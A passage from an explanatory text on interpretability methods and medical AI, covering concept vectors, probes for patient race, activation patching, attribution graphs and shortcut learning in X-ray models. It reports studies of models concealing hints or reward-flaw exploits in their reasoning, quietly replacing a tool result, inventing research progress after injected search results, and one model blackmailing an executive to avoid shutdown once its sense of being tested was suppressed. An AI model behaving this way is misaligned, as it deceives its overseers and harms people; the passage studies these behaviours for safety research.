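Instead of removing a property, researchers can measure what happens when they add a little more of it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept with example pictures. For "striped", a user might collect 30 photographs of striped objects. A linear probe learns to separate their activations from those of random pictures, and the direction from the random side to the striped side is the *concept activation vector*, v. The network's sensitivity to the concept for input x is:

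S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

Here ∇f lists how fast f, the network's score for a class, rises with each activation. The *TCAV score* is the share of inputs in the class for which S(x) is above zero. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small push of the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures.

In the X-ray example, the vector for "portable" is (0.71, −0.71). Taking f as the sum before the logistic function, network A has a sensitivity of 4 × 0.71 − 4 × 0.71 = 0, and network B has a sensitivity of 6 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = 2.84. The method therefore distinguishes the two networks, which the probe alone could not do. But the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a network with weights of 4.01 and 4 would get the same score as network B, although the type of machine would hardly affect its estimates.

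Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test correctly discarded a high score for "dotted" in zebra pictures.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. It trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people tried to answer the same question from saliency maps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

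Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, however, the network was also sensitive to aneurysms that are more typical of grade 2, and it often graded these mild cases as 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give those aneurysms less weight in grade 1.

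This explanation uses terms that a specialist can dispute, as physicians could dispute MYCIN's rules. But Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether changing the network would have fixed the errors, so the link between the aneurysms and the wrong grades remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Patient race in chest X-rays

The difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses is especially important when that information is a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it, with 0.5 being chance. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including ones from hospitals they had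 not trained on, although radiologists generally believe that the task is almost impossible.

Gichoya and colleagues looked for an explanation of how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and one ninth of an image was usually almost as good as the whole. The information seems to be spread throughout the image, so cropping or blurring would not reliably remove it.

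These networks learned to predict race because researchers trained them to. Gichoya and colleagues also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race. This probe succeeded too, even where race and disease were poorly correlated. The researchers concluded that networks that detect disease risk relying on race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) object in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the new layer learns its own weights, and that the original layer may combine the same activations in a way that ignores race, as network A ignores the type of machine. They consider such a network potentially safe. The danger arises when the direction that predicts disease also predicts race, because the network then cannot use one without the other.

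A successful probe may reveal little about whether a network uses the information it holds. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examines networks that outline the heart in magnetic resonance images. The researchers varied the mix of Black and White patients in the training data from all of one group to all of the other. Probes could decode race equally well every time, at about 0.95. A network trained on only one group could not have learned that race was useful for the task, so its activations must differ by race because the images do. The researchers still consider the differences between images a likely cause of unequal performance. A network can outline hearts less accurately in patients unlike those it trained on without using race as evidence.

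Other researchers have looked for a link between the patient attributes a network encodes and the groups it harms. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that probes recovered age, sex and race from frozen disease networks for X-rays, and that the pattern held in other types of medical image. It argues that such encoding leads to "fairness gaps", or differences in performance between groups of patients. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests this idea by measuring the correlation between how strongly a network encodes an attribute and how unfair it is. Suppose probes recover age from four versions of a network with AUCs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the gap in missed diagnoses between old and young patients grows from 2 to 8 percentage points across them, the network probably relies on age or something closely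 tied to it. If the gap is 5 points in every version, it has some other cause.

Unequal error rates do not themselves prove that a network uses race. Suppose a network detects 90% of cases in patients over 70 and 70% in younger ones, regardless of race. If 60% of the White patients with the disease are over 70, but only 30% of the Black patients are, the network will detect 82% of cases among White patients and 76% among Black patients. In one of the two datasets that Glocker and colleagues used, Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the others. The researchers therefore resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in features such as age and rate of disease. This removed part of the disparities between groups. The remaining disparities could come from the network's use of race or from differences that the matching did not cover.

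Removal experiments are rarer in medicine. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes one on a network that reads pathology reports to identify where a cancer is. The researchers deleted the few features this network shared with another that predicted race. Performance for White, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that the results did not depend much on those features. Other racial groups were too small for a precise answer, and the remaining features could still have carried some information about race.

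Some kinds of scan reveal race less readily. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did worse at other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

*Foundation models* are large networks that hospitals can adapt to many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a linear probe on one such model identified patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays better than three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found that another model's activations differed more between the sexes and between racial groups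 than those of a network trained on a single dataset. A hospital that adapts a foundation model often trains a new final layer on its own records. Whether the adapted system uses race then depends on that layer, so tests of the original model cannot show whether it does. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats encoding and use as separate questions.

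### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes usually take a layer's raw activations as input, but they can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder. Since many of those features correspond to concepts that people can name, a probe trained on them might need fewer examples and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear probe on those. They then compared choosing from five standard methods on raw activations with choosing from those five plus the new probe. In each case they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate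 test data, so that the larger set of methods couldn't benefit from lucky test results.

With plenty of data, the second researcher chose the sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. The probe also did not help on average when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with ordinary logistic regression, it was no better when some training labels were wrong, and it was often worse when the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language.

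The named features helped explain some of these failures. One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered sentences by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose accidental patterns and faulty labels in the data.

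Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Their comparison covers properties that researchers had already chosen and labelled, and a probe can test only for such properties. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it might reveal a property that nobody had thought to test for.

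## Tracing a computation inside a language model and comparing it with the model's own account

Removing information about a property from a network's activations can show that the network uses it, but not how the network gets from a list of symptoms to an answer. To trace the steps, researchers change activations while the network runs and see how later activations and the answer change. A language model can also write an explanation of its own steps. This explanation sometimes matches the trace, but in many experiments it left out something that had changed the answer.

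### Copying an activation from one run to another

*Activation patching* uses two inputs that lead to different outputs. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the first input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second input and record the output.
3. Run the second input again, but replace one activation with the value saved from the first run.
4. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation, and measure how much the output has changed.

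Both XOR networks from the first section output 0.97 for the input (1, 0) and 0.03 for the input (1, 1). The table shows the output for (1, 1) after a researcher replaces one hidden activation with its value from the run on (1, 0).

| Activation copied | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| H1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| H2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

In the first network, H2 detects that both inputs are on, and the output rises when the copied value removes that signal. In the second, H1 detects "input 1 without input 2", and the output rises when H1 comes on. Switching an input off had the same effect on both networks, but patching shows that they compute the output differently.

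The result depends on which two runs are compared. H1 seems unimportant in the first network only because its activation barely differs between these two runs (0.96 and 1.00). Copying H1 from a run with inputs 0, 0 into a run with inputs 1, 0 would cut the output from 0.97 to 0.02.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by the AI company Anthropic. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised the answer. The same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas activated features for California. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the first prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate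 step, although it also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

### From one activation to a graph

To run such a test, a researcher first has to know which features to swap. The researcher can find candidates with *attribution graphs*, which map how features affect one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed these graphs on an 18-layer language model.

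The first step is to build a more readable copy of the model. Language models contain layers of neurons, which process each token, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. In the copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features replaces the layers of neurons. The copy reuses the attention patterns from the original model's run and adds error terms to correct for what the features miss.

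Each active feature is a point in the graph, and arrows show how strongly one feature contributes to another. Suppose a feature for pregnancy has an activation of 3 and connects to a feature for a disease with a weight of 0.5, while a feature for headache has an activation of 2 and connects to the same disease feature with a weight of 0.1. Multiplying activation by weight gives arrow strengths of 1.5 and 0.2, so pregnancy contributes over seven times as much. Researchers then delete the weak arrows and group features with related meanings by hand.

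In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model was asked which one other symptom to check for. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt.

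The graph ran from the patient's symptoms to features for preeclampsia, and from there to features for its other signs. Pregnancy was the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders.

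This experiment confirms that the preeclampsia features affected the answer, but not the readable copy's estimates of how much each symptom counted. The model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so it agrees with the trace on the main point.

The model's rationale matched the graph less closely in the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain. Its stated rationale was that chest pain could indicate acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and would make the case more urgent. In the graph, breathlessness and swollen ankles fed into features for heart failure, but the listed symptoms contributed at most weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The rationale was medically sensible, but the graph did not confirm that the model had used it. Lindsey and colleagues could not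 tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or whether urgency had influenced it.

Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers published selected successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one part of a prompt and not another.

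### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this text discloses what influenced the answer. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 received worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and to write arguments for it. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

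Later *reasoning models* were trained to write long chains of thought, which might have made the text more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer when it left the hint out, so readers could not assume that a detailed explanation was complete.

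Researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the scoring that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These experiments compare answers with and without a hint, so they can detect an omission in the model's account but can't show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate five times the cosine of 23423, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for those steps made 0.8 less likely, and when the user suggested a different result, the model reasoned its way to that result. On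 an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested. The researchers had a good idea of what they would find, which made this easier than auditing a model for an unknown fault.

A model can also describe its method wrongly when nobody has planted a hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths, but when asked how it did the sum, it describes the school method of carrying the one. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, compare this to the fictitious accounts people often give of their own mental processes.

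### What a model can put into words

One explanation for these omissions is that a model can report only part of what it computes. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to find that part. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, they calculate:

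J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at one token in that layer, and h_final is the list after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final. Averaging over 1,000 texts cancels the effects peculiar to one text, leaving those that hold in general. Multiplying a new h by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word.

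Each word has its own direction in the space of activations. About 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at a time, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the activations that such small combinations can describe.

Although the J-space is small, it has a large effect on some answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens readout before the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model answered 6. On 50 prompts with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

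Another experiment separated what the model reports from what it does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
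| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

The model reported one language while writing in another, so its report and its writing must depend on partly different representations. Similarly, a chatbot asked why it made a decision could base its answer on its J-space even though other processing determined the decision.

Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at school mathematics if it had to answer immediately, but its performance fell less if it could write out the steps. They infer that the written steps stored results the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. But a chain of thought can include the arithmetic used to reach an answer and still omit something else that influenced it.

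Their audits found such omissions in Anthropic's own models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a software tool's wrong result with the right one without disclosing the change, while "secret" appeared in the lens readout. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", but the model's reply ignored the results and described invented research progress.

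The boundary of the J-space is still unclear. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve it, but in the experiments, removing the strongest directions badly damaged answers to open trivia questions while barely affecting multiple-choice knowledge questions. The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and it does not show how they relate, such as which caused which. Neel Nanda reproduced the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false alarms.

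### Asking a chatbot for its reasons

A clinician or official who asks a chatbot for its reasons gets more generated text, and the factual claims in it are worth checking against the patient's or applicant's records. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) studied whether language models could be prompted to imitate clinicians' reasoning and still diagnose accurately. A doctor can check reasoning in that form more easily, but the model may have reached its diagnosis in another way.

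When an explanation leaves out a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor played no part. Suppose an applicant's nationality changes 20 of every 100 recommendations a chatbot makes, and the chatbot's explanations mention this in a quarter of those cases, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with the hints. Nationality then goes unmentioned in 95 explanations, and it changed the recommendation in 15 of those cases. An explanation that does not mention nationality therefore lowers the probability that it mattered only from 20% to about 16%. The rates in a benefits office could be quite different, since Chen and colleagues studied planted hints in test questions.

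The official can learn more by changing the nationality in the application and asking the chatbot again. Chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt, so the official needs to run each version several times. Even if the recommendation stays the same, nationality could affect the recommendation in other applications.

An attribution graph might reveal more, but an outside user normally can't access the model's activations. Even with access, a trained researcher typically needs one to two hours to get an overall picture of how the model processes a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues warn against treating their medical example as a reason to trust a model's answers without a human expert.

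### Several circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that produces a behaviour. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR and tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. The other was to start with a possible algorithm and search for activations that match its steps.

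Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. In the first XOR network, for example, a reader can treat high activity in H2 as "both inputs are on" or low activity as "at least one input is off". These descriptions are equivalent, but other explanations can attribute the behaviour to different parts of the network.

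Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. For some purposes, an explanation may be enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it. The preeclampsia experiment meets that standard for a narrow claim, because suppressing the features changed the answer as expected. A hospital that wanted to certify the model's whole diagnostic procedure would need to rule out other circuits that might behave differently with other patients.

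### Whether safety requires knowledge of the whole system

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires this broader kind of knowledge. They say much of explainable AI divides a system into small problems and never explains how the trained system works as a whole. They recommend looking for the system's functional organisation with coordinated strategies like those biologists use to study organisms.

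Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in *reward models*, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one of 100 cases when the same text appeared outside a dialogue. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced several of the model's odd habits, such as adding a verse about the poem it had just written (from about 48% to 12%). An explanation of one poem would not have revealed that the same features were active in every dialogue.

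The same model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another habit from its training. In the graph, most of the influence towards chocolate came from connections that bypassed the shared features, so someone who knew only the general mechanism would have missed the stronger cause.

Safety does not always require such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, relying on experience of its effects. A hospital can also limit what a program does and have a clinician check each result. But these approaches depend on the system behaving in use as it did in testing. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. After the researchers suppressed directions for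 words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Kästner and Crook's argument is much stronger for a system like this, because its behaviour in tests did not fully show what it might do.

Nobody yet has the knowledge Kästner and Crook ask for. Sharkey and colleagues list what is missing, including a sound theory of how to divide a network into parts and better ways to validate descriptions of those parts. They also warn that guessing a mechanism is unreliable, citing a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale with a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. They say people understand a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. Attribution graphs have helped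 with such practical goals in selected cases, but Kästner and Crook's argument calls for something closer to that kind of prediction. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their method would probably miss important unsafe computations, so finding no problem with it is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

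## Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have found several models that did well in tests by relying on patterns no doctor would accept as reasons. They discovered some of these faults by using outside data and others by using readable models or explanations. But in experiments, clinicians who received explanations of a model's predictions for individual patients did not reliably notice when the model was wrong.

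### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one dataset, the networks predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

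The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, the pattern that Samek and colleagues cite. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The researchers were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern, though Caruana and colleagues do not report that anyone checked. The pattern would have been hard to find by reading the weights, because a network has no single weight for asthma. The asthma input feeds into many hidden units, each of which combines it with the patient's age, breathing rate and other inputs.

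The project could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because nobody knew what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk too. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

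Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a *generalized additive model* with pairwise interactions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input changes the risk, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of inputs. The logistic function turns the total into a probability. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which gives a risk of 10%. An asthma term of −0.3 lowers the total to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6%. A doctor who sees the graph for asthma can set the term to zero, which restores the 10% risk, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk.

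This model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they would investigate before editing the model. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered normal rates as 0.

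The asthma case is strong evidence that people can find dangerous patterns by reading a model, but weaker evidence that this one would have gone unnoticed in a network. With only 46 named inputs, an analyst could switch asthma on and off for every patient, average the change in the network's output, and repeat this for each of the other inputs. This would probably have revealed the asthma pattern. It could still have missed a pattern that affected only patients with a certain combination of three characteristics, and 46 inputs have 15,180 such combinations. The additive model cannot contain three-way patterns, because none of its terms involves more than two inputs.

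Larger additive models are harder to check. Caruana and colleagues fitted one to the records of 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs, to predict readmission within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so instead of trying to examine them all, they listed the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. The model gave one patient a 93% risk, mainly because of 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Unlike a LIME explanation, the list gives the exact amount that each term added to the model's score. But a dangerous pattern could remain in a term that nobody had examined.

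### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

An X-ray has no named inputs that a doctor could check one by one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks with about seven million parameters to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They had 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. The Indiana set contained 39 cases of pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise (0.745 to 0.885), but the drop was statistically significant.

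The misleading cue was the hospital each picture came from. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's pictures and 1.2% of NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's pictures showed patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its pneumonia labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned the disease only as a possibility. Ranking every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. This is because, in a random pair of one picture with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH roughly three-quarters of the time. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank pictures from the same hospital, and on those the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

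Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. Heatmaps for this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH picture were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have removed the information about the hospital, just as cropping does not remove information about race.

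Like a probe, the second network showed that the pictures contained the information, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore varied how useful the information was. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
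|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the original hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. When pneumonia rates at the original hospitals were equal, the gap in performance almost disappeared. Tests on outside data had revealed the fault, and this experiment provided the best evidence of its cause. Explanations of the pneumonia network's decisions contributed little to either finding.

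A hospital that trains a model only for its own use can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatient X-rays (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one set of images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

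Testing a network on data from other hospitals cannot reveal that it relies on a misleading cue if that cue is present at those hospitals too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model might do well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet. The asthma pattern would also appear at any hospital that gives asthmatic patients intensive care.

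### Markers, shoulders and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from NIH's collection of 112,120, so a network could use any systematic difference between the two collections to predict the diagnosis.

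When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on images from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem, as did the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

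The drop showed that something was wrong. To find the cues the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline pictures. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained *generative adversarial networks* to make negative pictures resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably gave the altered pictures the opposite diagnosis.

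DeGrave and colleagues then tested individual cues. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative picture multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative picture and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another picture, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These are single examples, so they do not show how often each cue decided a diagnosis. They do confirm that cues highlighted by the maps influenced the predictions, which the maps alone could not establish.

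Some of the cues also worked in the outside data. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative pictures in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. The networks' remaining performance on outside data may therefore also have come partly from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that outside testing is not enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

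Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each check whether one type of cue separates the positive images from the negative ones. These classifiers showed that sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This approach can find only the kinds of cue that someone has thought to check.

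### Clinicians given a biased model

A clinician with one patient and one saliency map is in a much weaker position than DeGrave and colleagues, who could compare many pictures and run experiments on a model they suspected. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in JAMA on whether clinicians could use such maps to recognise a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed real cases, including X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patients' breathing failure.

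Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 231 clinicians saw only the predictions, while 226 also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had relied on. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

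Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each model and, in brackets, the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | About 64% (about −9) |

Healthcare Dive reports that the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may have helped slightly, but they did not protect the clinicians from most of the biased models' effect.

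More faithful heatmaps would probably not have solved the problem. The researchers had trained the age-biased model to predict age, and its heatmaps correctly showed it relying on bones instead of lungs, but many clinicians did not draw the right conclusion. Nearly 67% of the clinicians had not known that models could be systematically biased. A heatmap also shows where a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a vertebra cannot tell from it that the model rates every patient over 80 as likely to have pneumonia. The researchers suggest that training or written explanations might work better, but they tested neither.

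The average figures can also make a biased model look safer than it is. If these averages held in practice, a model with heatmaps would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased. But the biased predictions could all concern the same group, such as patients over 80, who would then be worse off than without AI.

### Whether explanations improve on the prediction alone

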